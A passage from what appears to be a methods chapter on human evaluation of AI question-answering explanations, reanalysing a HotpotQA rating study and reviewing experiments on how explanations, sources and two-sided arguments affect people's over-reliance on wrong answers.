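The caption's scale doesn't fit the two odd systems well either. On that scale, workers would have accepted AMGN's answers less often than random text, even though its answer F1 of 83% is one of the highest in the study. The simplest guess is that somebody coded the ratings for these two systems as 0 and 1 and those for the other thirteen as 1 and 2. Workers would then have accepted about 90% of AMGN's answers, as they did for similar systems.

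The standard deviation of all correctness ratings, which the researchers give as 0.43, fits this guess slightly better than it fits the caption's scale. With two options one point apart, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that workers accept. Under the guess, p is about 73% and the standard deviation would be 0.44. Under the caption's scale, p is 80% and the standard deviation would be 0.40, if the researchers calculated it before rescaling. This is weak evidence because the published ratings are rounded.

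Schuff's later dissertation has the same table, with the same caption and the same two ratings of 0.9. It doesn't show whether the mistake is only in the table or also in the data behind the study's other results. If the mistake is in the data, the analysis treated AMGN's answers as less convincing than random ones, and every result that involves correctness ratings is somewhat distorted.

The acceptance rates below assume options of 1 and 2. Anyone who wants to reuse the correctness ratings should go back to the individual responses. The helpfulness and understanding ratings don't have this problem.

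### Why workers accepted answers without support

Workers accepted about 70% of the gold answers that came with random sentences. Nothing on the screen showed that these answers were right, and the low explanation ratings suggest that workers noticed.

Some workers may have already known the answers, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the 70%. In the 2020 study, participants said they already knew the answer in at most an eighth of their responses. Those were different people, though, and a vague memory can make an answer seem right even when a worker wouldn't say they already knew it.

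Workers may also have searched the web. The form asked them not to, but nothing stopped them. They took an average of 43.8 seconds per question with random sentences and 41.4 seconds with gold ones. The difference would probably be larger if they had often looked up the unsupported answers. But average times for the real systems range from 42 to 118 seconds, even though most of their explanations are about equally long. Time seems to depend heavily on which five people rated a system, so these figures can't rule out searching.

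A third possibility is that workers tended to accept anything that looked like a proper answer, such as an area when the question asked for an area. That would include the gold answers but exclude most of the random ones. Workers can't have clicked "correct" regardless of the answer, since they rejected nearly all of the random ones. The raters in the study by Lamm and colleagues also leaned towards accepting answers.

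The mental effort ratings make this habit less convincing as the only explanation. At the end of the study, workers rated on a nine-point scale how much effort it took to decide whether answers were correct. The average was 7.8 for gold answers with random sentences and no higher than 5.8 for any other system. People who accept answers out of habit wouldn't normally find the task so hard. These workers may have been trying to recall or work out the answers, or were frustrated. With only five people, one or two unusual workers could also have raised the average considerably.

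Some workers did the opposite and rejected any answer the explanation failed to support. One wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." For this worker, "incorrect" includes answers that may well be right. The five workers in this condition accepted 70% of answers on average, but their individual rates may have differed widely. If one had followed this rule and rejected all 25 answers, the other four would have accepted 87.5% on average.

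Schuff and colleagues suggest rewording the correctness item in response to this comment. Adding a third option, "I can't tell from this explanation", would distinguish workers who are unsure from those who reject the answer, but some workers would use it to avoid deciding. A researcher could instead keep the two options and ask afterward whether the explanation alone was enough to decide.

The two options, correct and incorrect, also don't fit an answer that is half right. In another comment, a worker complained that a question asked about two players but the system gave a correct answer for only one. His rating of the whole answer can't show that he noticed this.

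### Why the difference disappears in real systems

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 20 measures, some automatic and some from workers. Factor analysis finds groups of measures that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of an underlying factor. They tried 14 methods for choosing the number of factors, and the most common result was four factors, which four of the methods gave.

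The correctness rating fell into a group with the automatic scores for answers. Helpfulness and understanding shared another group with usability and a few scores that combine answers and explanations. The other two groups contain only automatic scores. On this evidence, workers separate the answer from the explanation but don't clearly separate the two questions about the explanation.

The size of the loadings weakens that conclusion. A loading is the correlation between a measure and its factor, and its square is the share of the measure's variation that the factor accounts for. Understanding has a loading of 0.79 and helpfulness 0.63, so the factor accounts for about 62% of the variation in understanding but only about 40% in helpfulness. If the two ratings had nothing else in common, their correlation would be 0.79 × 0.63, or about 0.50, so they could still differ considerably. The study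 is also small for this method, with only 75 workers for 20 measures.

The choice of systems matters even more. Real systems learn from examples in which the answer and the sentences belong together, so they usually get both right or both wrong. The next table lists the ten real systems by answer F1.

| System | Answer F1 | Correctness rating | Helpfulness rating | Understanding rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
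| FE2H on ALBERT | 84.4% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| AMGN | 82.8% | 0.9 (see above) | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Longformer | 81.3% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| S2G-large | 80.2% | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| HGN | 79.4% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Text-CAN | 74.0% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| SAE | 72.8% | 1.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| IRC | 72.5% | 1.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| DecompRC | 69.8% | 0.9 (see above) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GRN | 66.7% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

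Helpfulness and understanding ratings differ by at most 0.4 points in any row and correlate at 0.85 across the ten systems. A researcher who had data on only these systems would reasonably conclude that the two items measure the same thing.

Across the fifteen constructed systems, ratings of helpfulness and understanding correlate at 0.83. Without the system that pairs random answers with gold sentences, the correlation rises to 0.98. (Both figures are calculated from the published averages.) That one system was enough to show that the two ratings can differ, but not enough to make them separate factors.

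Workers tolerated a lot of irrelevant text in the fifth constructed system. It gave the gold answer and used all ten paragraphs as its explanation, an average of about 41 sentences or 924 words in total. Workers still rated it 5.6 for helpfulness and 5.0 for understanding. Its usability score was slightly higher than that of the gold sentences alone (85.8 against 83.3 out of 100), though a gap that small means little with five workers each. Workers seem to have cared most that the explanation included the supporting text somewhere.

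Usability scores also followed understanding ratings more closely than they followed helpfulness ratings. Workers gave random answers with gold sentences a usability score of only 20.8, despite the helpfulness rating of 5.4. An explanation that makes every answer easy to reject can earn a high helpfulness rating, but a system whose answers must all be rejected is of little use.

### Comparing the ratings with automatic scores

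If workers keep the questions apart, different automatic scores should correlate with different ratings. Schuff and colleagues measured these correlations with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of cases that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the measures always agree on the order, and 0 means they agree as often as they disagree. The dissertation gives the individual figures.

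| Automatic score | Correctness rating | Helpfulness rating | Understanding rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Sentence F1 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Joint F1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| LocA | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Words in the explanation | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness ratings correlate with the quality of the sentences and hardly at all with the quality of the answer. Understanding ratings correlate most strongly with joint F1, which is high only if both the answer and the sentences are good. The constructed systems show the same pattern, but the correlations don't independently confirm it, because they include those systems, which probably produce much of the contrast.

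Most of the correlations are weak, even for joint F1, which determines a system's place on the HotpotQA leaderboard. Joint F1 multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the explanation, does the same for recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two products. In an example from Schuff, a system correctly gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km² and shows two sentences as its explanation, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the other giving Ghanzi's area as 117,910 km². One of them is a gold sentence, so the system gets a joint F1 of 0.5, although neither sentence gives the desert's size.

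The score also gives some good explanations zero. If a system gives a wrong answer and shows exactly the sentences that led to it, but none are gold sentences, both the answer and the explanation get zero. Schuff argues that the explanation deserves more, because it lets the user see what went wrong.

LocA, the share of answers that appear in the explanation, is only 12% for S2G-large, about the same as for random answers with gold sentences, yet workers gave S2G-large an understanding rating of 6.1. The system's answer F1 is 80% and its sentence F1 is 88%, so most of its answers must be in its explanations. The researchers had to look for matching text instead of exact positions, and a difference in formatting, such as lower-case answers, could have hidden most matches. They use S2G-large to show that different scores rank systems differently, but part of the difference in rankings probably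 comes from measurement error.

Schuff and colleagues report that joint F1 also became less informative over time. They compared it with workers' ratings for leaderboard systems submitted in overlapping 12-month periods, from 2019 to the start of 2022. The correlations were moderately positive at first, then declined, and some became negative. The researchers see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

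That may be right, but ten systems spread over three years leave only a few in each period. The decline could also have happened simply because most later systems were good, so their scores were close together and small chance differences between groups of five workers decided their ranking. Eight of the ten real systems have helpfulness ratings between 5.8 and 6.3, which leaves little variation for any score to predict. For correctness, a single miscoded system such as AMGN could also have changed the result for its period.

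Because no single score captures every aspect of quality, Schuff and colleagues propose ranking systems without averaging their scores. A system goes in the top group if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Researchers then don't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of understanding is worth. But when Schuff and colleagues applied the method to the workers' ratings, effort and time, the system with random answers and gold sentences was in the top group. Workers could reject its answers quickly and with little effort, and no other system matched it on both speed and effort. A minimum standard for correctness would have excluded it.

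### How one rating can affect another

Even workers who understand the difference between the statements may let one judgement influence the next, as raters apparently did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. In a question-answering task, workers who think the answer is wrong may also mark down the explanation.

In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported ratings separately for explanations of right and wrong predictions. They had two language models answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and used a network of related concepts to estimate which of them influenced each choice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then turned these concepts into explanations, about 180 words long, of why the model chose its answer and rejected the others. Fifty people recruited through Prolific rated 20 of the explanations on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from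 0 to 1.

| Rating | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| The explanation is accurate | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The lower accuracy rating is unsurprising because an explanation that argues for a wrong answer will often contain something false. The gap in understandability is more interesting because a clear argument can lead to a wrong conclusion. People may have marked the explanations down because they disagreed with the answer. The arguments for wrong answers may also have been harder to follow, because the language models had to justify a poor choice. One of the three experts who also rated the explanations said the reasoning stayed clear even when the prediction was wrong.

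The published averages also imply that only two or three of the 20 explanations were for wrong predictions. The overall understandability rating was 0.89, which is the average you get if 10–15% of the explanations score 0.74 and the rest 0.91. With so few, one badly written explanation could account for much of the gap. Chen and colleagues also found that people who considered an explanation understandable tended to trust it (r = 0.71), but this correlation can't show which impression came first.

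The order of the items could also affect the ratings. On the form that Schuff and colleagues used, workers first judged the answer, then rated helpfulness and then understanding. A worker who has just judged an answer correct may want to justify that verdict by agreeing that the explanation helped. The understanding item looks almost the same as the helpfulness item, so a tired worker can easily click the same number again. That would make the two ratings more alike than workers' actual opinions. Schuff and colleagues don't report varying the order, so their results can't show how large such effects are.

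It still seems best to ask for the verdict first, since rating an explanation could make workers read it more carefully and change their verdict. Half the workers can then rate helpfulness before understanding, and the other half can rate understanding first. If each rating comes out the same in both positions, order probably isn't a serious problem. A researcher could test whether giving a verdict affects the explanation ratings by having another group rate only the explanations, although those workers would probably still judge the answers silently.

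### Crossing answers with explanations

The fifteen-system study doesn't include the case of a believable wrong answer with an explanation that leads to it. Without this case, it is unclear whether workers gave random answers low understanding ratings because they saw that the explanation didn't lead to the answer or because the answers were absurd.

A crossed design can separate these causes by showing every answer with every explanation. Schuff's example about Ghanzi already contains the parts needed for this design. All workers read that Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari, but the answer and the second sentence vary.

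| Answer | Second sentence gives | Verdict of a careful worker | Helpfulness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 km² (right) | the Kalahari's area | correct | high | high |
| 900,000 km² (right) | Ghanzi's area | unsure | low | low |
| 117,910 km² (wrong) | the Kalahari's area | incorrect | high | low |
| 117,910 km² (wrong) | Ghanzi's area | incorrect | probably high | high |

The last three columns show the ratings expected if workers keep the questions apart. In the last row, a careful worker can see that the system used the area of the wrong place, but a less careful one may accept the answer and give the same ratings.

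Because both sentences appear equally often with both answers, the researcher can calculate two separate effects on understanding:

matching effect = average of the two matching cells − average of the two mismatched cells

answer effect = average for the right answer − average for the wrong answer

The matching cells are the first and last rows. If workers rate only whether the explanation leads to the answer, the matching effect will be large and the answer effect close to zero. If their opinion of the answer also affects the rating, the answer effect will be above zero. The same calculation doesn't work for helpfulness, because a mismatched explanation can be very helpful for rejecting a wrong answer.

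Adding an unrelated explanation to both answers, 117,910 km² and 900,000 km², would help explain why workers accept answers without support. If workers accept both equally often, they are probably accepting anything that looks like an answer. If they accept the right figure more often, some of them must know it, work it out or look it up.

In the fifteen-system study, each worker saw only one kind of combination, so someone who got nonsense answers would soon have concluded that the system was broken. Mixing the combinations within each worker's 25 questions prevents this, as long as nobody sees the same question twice. But the answers then seem to come from a single erratic system, so workers' ratings of its overall usability would mean little.

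Researchers can also take some of the wrong answers from a real system's mistakes. They can look for wrong answers that appear in the system's own explanation, then replace that explanation with the gold sentences to create the mismatched version. These mistakes are more realistic than random text, though an accurate system may not make many of them.

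## What raters may consult: the explanation alone, source passages or the web

When a system states that the Kalahari covers 900,000 km², a rater can trust the figure or look it up. Researchers decide which by choosing what raters may read. That choice changes what a rating of "correct" means, even if the rating question is worded the same way.

| Condition | What the rater may read | What accepting an answer means |
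|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | the question, the answer and the explanation | the explanation, together with what she already knew, persuaded her |
| Supplied passages | the same, plus source text chosen by the researcher or the system | she found support for the answer in that text |
| Free search | anything on the web | the answer is true as far as she could find out |

Schuff and colleagues let raters consult only the explanation in their study of fifteen systems. Lamm and colleagues supplied source passages, as did Pafla and colleagues. Hosking and colleagues had workers use Wikipedia and Google to look for factual errors.

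Suppose a system answers that the Kalahari covers 90,000 km² and makes up a fluent sentence to support it. A careful worker who sees only this explanation has no reason to reject the answer. If she also had the source passage from an encyclopedia, she could see that the figure is wrong, and with a search engine she could find that passage herself. The analysis counts her as mistaken if she accepts the answer in any of the three conditions. But when she sees only the explanation, her mistake mostly reflects how convincing it was rather than how carelessly she worked.

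### What explanation-only rating gains

When raters may read only the explanation, they all judge an item on the same evidence. If they can also search the web freely, one worker might find the right article in ten seconds while another gives up, and their ratings then differ for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Restricting raters to the explanation also makes its effect easier to measure. Suppose an explanation raises verification accuracy from 60% to 80% among people who don't search, while people who search get 90% right with or without it. If half of each group searches, accuracy is 75% without the explanation and 85% with it. The measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 10, even though the explanation is the same.

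Explanation-only rating is also faster and cheaper. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured the difference. They hired 80 people through Prolific to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all were difficult because their writers, working from Wikipedia articles, had tried to fool the reader. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons".

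Each of the five conditions had 16 people. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program had found for each claim, about 1,900 words in total. The third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same ten paragraphs and had to state whether the claim was true. The fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

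| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | not stated | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 2.53 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | about 77% (calculated) | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% (calculated) | not stated | 73% | 56% |

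The last two columns separate the claims by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right (78%) or wrong. The calculated figures are approximate because they combine these columns in that proportion.

With the explanation, people were about as accurate as with the passages and took less than half the time. At the study's minimum pay of $14 an hour, each verdict cost about 24 cents with the explanation and about 59 cents with the passages.

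These averages combine very different results for claims ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it judged wrongly. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, worse than people who saw only the claim. There were only two possible verdicts, so they must have followed ChatGPT's wrong one the other 65% of the time. Copying ChatGPT's verdict on every claim would have given 78% accuracy, higher than the average for people who read its explanations. Si and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without the reasons, so it isn't clear how much the reasons added to the verdict's influence.

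Which condition gives more accurate verdicts depends on how often the system is right. If q is the share of claims on which ChatGPT is right, then

accuracy with the explanation = 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q)

accuracy with the passages = 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

The explanation and the passages are equal when q is about 70%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the explanation would give 84% and the passages 78%. ChatGPT's explanations date from the summer of 2023, and a current model would presumably be right more often, which favours the explanation. But the calculation assumes that people would catch errors at the same rate, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

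The 35% is an important result for a researcher studying how explanations affect readers, and letting raters search would have hidden it. But it also means that explanation-only rating is a poor way to collect labels that show which answers are true, for example to train another system.

### What the explanation can hide

People who see only an explanation can catch errors that are visible in the explanation itself, such as contradictions. Si and colleagues found that 41% of the participants who correctly rejected a wrong explanation in this condition had noticed a contradiction in it. In one example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was interred in the Bronx. When participants also had source passages, 64% of those who rejected a wrong explanation relied on the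 passages and only 16% on a contradiction.

Raters who see only the explanation may miss an invented fact, because it need not contradict anything else in the explanation. Showing only the explanation therefore suited the fifteen-system study, which used sentences copied from Wikipedia, better than it would suit a study of free-text explanations. Even copied text can mislead if the system cuts it short, as in the fragment about horilka from potatoes.

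An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out something the rater needs. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) studies this using HotpotQA. In one example, the question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answered "Alicia Vikander" and showed a paragraph about the film. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

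Goyal and colleagues analysed responses from 95 people on Prolific, each of whom judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One group saw only the paragraph that contained the gold answer. A second group also saw the other paragraph needed to check the answer, which the researchers call the background. For a third group, the second paragraph was the background for some questions and, for others, a paragraph on a related topic that did not help in checking the answer. The fourth group saw the background with the key sentences highlighted.

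| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 89% | 61% | 73% |
| With the needed background | 88% | 47% | 77% |
| Mixed group, needed background | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| Mixed group, off-target background | 74% | 60% | 65% |

Giving raters the needed background reduced over-reliance by 14 points and barely changed how often they accepted right answers. This suggests they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the evidence is just at the threshold the researchers set after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.01). Overall accuracy rose by four points, which was not significant. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would give a gain of about 6.5 points.

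Without the background, people still accepted 61% of the wrong answers, although they often lacked a fact they needed. One participant noticed that some articles covered only half of the question but explained, "I think most of the time, AI made the right prediction". He was right about this system, but his verdicts partly reflect his expectations of it rather than what he learned from the explanation.

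People were also more confident in their wrong verdicts when they had the background, averaging 3.89 out of 5 compared with 3.55 without it, but this difference did not meet the corrected significance threshold. Highlighting the key sentences made little difference, and people accepted 46% of wrong answers with the highlights.

Supplying more text can also mislead people. In the mixed group, people accepted only 74% of the right answers when the background was irrelevant, perhaps because they took this as a sign that the answer was wrong. When researchers supply passages, their results therefore depend partly on how well the person or system selecting the passages did so. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest.

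A researcher can get some of this benefit without changing what raters may consult. Before the study, she can check whether each explanation contains enough information to settle the question, then report results separately for sufficient and insufficient explanations. A rater who accepts a wrong answer despite a sufficient explanation has made an avoidable mistake, while one who accepts it with an insufficient explanation is closer to guessing.

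### Links that people rarely open

People who use a question-answering system at home can search the web to check its answers, but they often don't, even when the source is one click away. A study that forbids raters to search may therefore still resemble ordinary use.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people from Prolific on difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from "Theta", supposedly an AI system, but the researchers had prepared all the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each person answered eight questions, which covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The researchers asked participants not to do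 their own searches but let them open the links, most of which led to accurate and relevant pages.

The last column estimates the result for a more accurate system, assuming people would accept answers at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with half of the answers right | Accuracy with 90% right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
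| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

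An explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and led to the best accuracy when half of the answers were wrong. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the explanation alone would lead to better accuracy than the sources alone, because people would usually be right to agree with the system. Kim and colleagues also point out that sources alone could do worse when a system is much more accurate than its users.

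People opened a source in 26% of the cases where they had the option, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who did took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08) and were right more often (60% against 49%). When Theta was wrong, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't open a source. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful in general. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening at least one page that was probably accurate.

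These figures weaken the complaint that explanation-only rating is unrealistic, because if most users never check sources, a rater who can't check is in much the same position. But people paid to answer trivia questions have little reason to open links, and someone looking up the dose of a medicine may be far more careful. In an earlier part of the same study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources much more often (64%), though the researcher's presence may have encouraged them.

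Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. For the question about South America, one explanation gave the answer "yes" but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which means Brazil has only about half of the continent's population. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with an inconsistent explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. This agrees with what Si and colleagues found about contradictions. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, so the difference may be due to those three questions being easier.

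Links can improve people's ratings even if nobody opens them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, although they opened a source in only 28% of these cases. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by showing people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

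Ding and colleagues also found lower trust among participants who checked the citations. Finding a useless source would reduce trust, but people who already doubted the answer may also have been more likely to check.

If one system shows five links and another shows none, some of the difference in their helpfulness ratings may come from the presence of links alone. To account for this, a researcher can give both systems the same number of links or include a control condition with random links. If random links raise the rating as much as relevant ones, raters are responding to how the page looks.

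### An answer can have support and still be false

Researchers can ask raters who have sources whether those sources support the answer, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is true. They took this approach with two early systems that cited web pages.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model at OpenAI to search the web, quote passages and write a paragraph based on them. Contractors compared pairs of answers to the same question. Most of the questions were "explain it like I'm five" questions from Reddit. The contractors read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer. A comparison took about ten minutes, roughly ten times as long as raters took to judge one of ChatGPT's explanations in the study by Si and colleagues.

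The contractors did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues argue that this rule is clearer than asking whether a claim is true, so contractors should agree more often. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 73% of the time. Without a matching figure for contractors who checked the facts themselves, this doesn't show that the rule improved agreement.

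*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that gives a short answer and a quotation from a web page. Raters decided whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable and relevant reply) and whether the quotation supported it. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation was enough, without any other information, to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer that the rater happened to know was false did not count as supported.

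The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both used the word "supported", but they treated what raters already knew in nearly opposite ways. WebGPT's rule let common knowledge make up for a missing reference, while GopherCite's let a rater's own knowledge count only against an answer.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". Annotators judge in two stages whether the sources support what a model has written. Roughly, an answer is attributable if it is true with "according to this source" in front of it, which is possible even if the source is mistaken.

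When asked about the dog in *Scooby-Doo*, GopherCite answered "A Great Dane dog" and quoted a passage that mentions a "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". If the quotation had stopped after the names of the four teenagers in the series, the answer would still be true, but the quotation would no longer support it. An answer can also be false even though its source supports it. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", which Nakano and colleagues present as an example of quoting from an unreliable source.

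| Answer and evidence | Supported under WebGPT's rule | Supported under GopherCite's rule | Attributable to the source | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Dane, full quotation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Great Dane, quotation cut short | only if the rater considers it common knowledge | no | no | yes |
| Wishes come true, quotation that agrees | no, if the rater distrusts the source | no, if the rater knows better | yes | no |

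Under GopherCite's rule, a rater who sees only the quotation about wishes and knows nothing against it would have to mark the answer as supported. Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported, but Menick and colleagues acknowledge that answers with supporting evidence can be false, as their tests on questions built around common misconceptions showed. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) similarly warns that even a correctly cited passage can be wrong or misleading without its context.

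Nakano and colleagues note that their training procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. GopherCite forces every quotation to match the page word for word, so the model can't invent one. But the model writes its answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it. A rater who sees only that quotation can't tell whether the rest of the page contradicts it.

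Whenever raters have sources, it seems best to ask them separately whether the passage supports the answer and whether the answer is correct. Raters can judge support from the passage alone. "Correct" can then keep its ordinary meaning, and the researcher can count the answers rated as supported but incorrect.

### What free search can establish

Letting raters search the web freely comes closest to testing whether an answer is true, but their ratings then depend on what they can find and understand. For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references, hired new contractors and told them to check claims with a search engine. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The researchers still considered their reference-based evaluation more meaningful, because judging whether an answer is accurate often takes expertise even with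 a search engine.

The instructions also told contractors to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the last ten years, so "Barack Obama", "Donald Trump" and "Joe Biden" were all acceptable answers for the current US president. HotpotQA needs a similar rule, because its gold answers come from 2018 or earlier and a worker who searches today may find a newer answer.

Ordinary workers can do this kind of checking reasonably well. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports thousands of crowd workers' judgements on whether public statements were true, which often agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It also analyses the workers' search queries and the web pages they used. Such a record is worth keeping in any free-search study, because researchers can then see whether a worker looked anything up, whether her source was good, and whether she had only found the same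 claim repeated elsewhere or an AI-written summary at the top of the search results.

### Showing arguments for both sides

Showing people the case against an answer as well as the case for it can reduce over-reliance without letting them search. In the study by Si and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. By these figures, showing both explanations improves overall accuracy only if the system is right less than 60% of the time.

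A language model can argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, with 2,326. The explanation against it correctly placed him fifth, but the explanation in favour presented third place as confirmed by Wikipedia and misled some participants. Participants most often decided by which side seemed more convincing, and one wrote that the supporting explanation "seems like it's trying too hard". In 27% of cases, both explanations led to the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. That helped participants, but a better model might not make this mistake.

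In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested arguments written by people. They paid 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for the right or wrong answer to a question, with up to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. In a survey afterwards, those who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

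This suggests that workers benefited from the evidence but not from the persuasion. As the researchers point out, the study doesn't rule out that other kinds of debate could help, because each writer argued separately and never replied to the other side. A reply could have exposed a misleading extract. A quarter of the workers surveyed also said they mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable because one argument in each pair supported a wrong answer.

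For rating tasks, two-sided explanations also have the drawback of changing what workers rate. If a system normally shows one explanation, a helpfulness rating for a pair of opposing ones is weak evidence of how helpful the system is. A researcher could instead leave the system's own explanation unchanged and add source extracts for and against the answer.

### Judging before and after a search

Researchers can ask each worker to judge an answer twice, first from the explanation alone and then after searching the web. This lets researchers measure both how persuasive the explanation is and whether people can find the truth.

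*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Participants judged whether a news item was true, then saw an AI system's rating, in some versions with an explanation, and judged again. Free-text explanations improved the crowd workers' performance but not the journalists'. Explanations could also lead crowd workers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong. In the design proposed here, the second verdict follows an independent search instead of the system's output, but the analysis is much the same.

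Suppose workers give 100 first verdicts on wrong answers, and after searching they give 100 second verdicts on the same answers.

| First verdict | Accept after searching | Reject after searching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Reject | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Over-reliance falls from 50% to 25%. The 30 verdicts that changed from accept to reject are the most informative, because the explanation had persuaded the worker of something that a search could disprove. The researcher can check those explanations for invented facts, selective quotations or gaps. The 20 unchanged acceptances are harder to interpret, because the worker may have found nothing useful or may have searched only for pages that agreed with her.

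People may also be reluctant to change a verdict once they have given it. To measure this, the researcher needs a second group that searches straight away. If that group accepted only 15% of the wrong answers, the first verdict would account for about ten of the 25 points that remained. To limit the amount of searching, the researcher can ask for it on a random fifth of the questions and reveal which ones only after the first verdict. Because workers don't know in advance which questions they will search, they have no reason to read the explanation less carefully.

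Workers should rate an explanation's helpfulness before they search. Once a worker learns that an explanation was false, she can no longer report how helpful it seemed when she believed it. If she rates it again after searching, any drop shows how much of her first rating depended on not having checked.

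## Recruiting crowd workers and checking their work

Telling workers to use only the explanation achieves little if they ignore the instruction or click through without reading. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing whom to recruit, what to pay for and how to check the work. The right choices depend on whether they need accurate labels or want to find out how ordinary users react.

### Three ways to recruit raters

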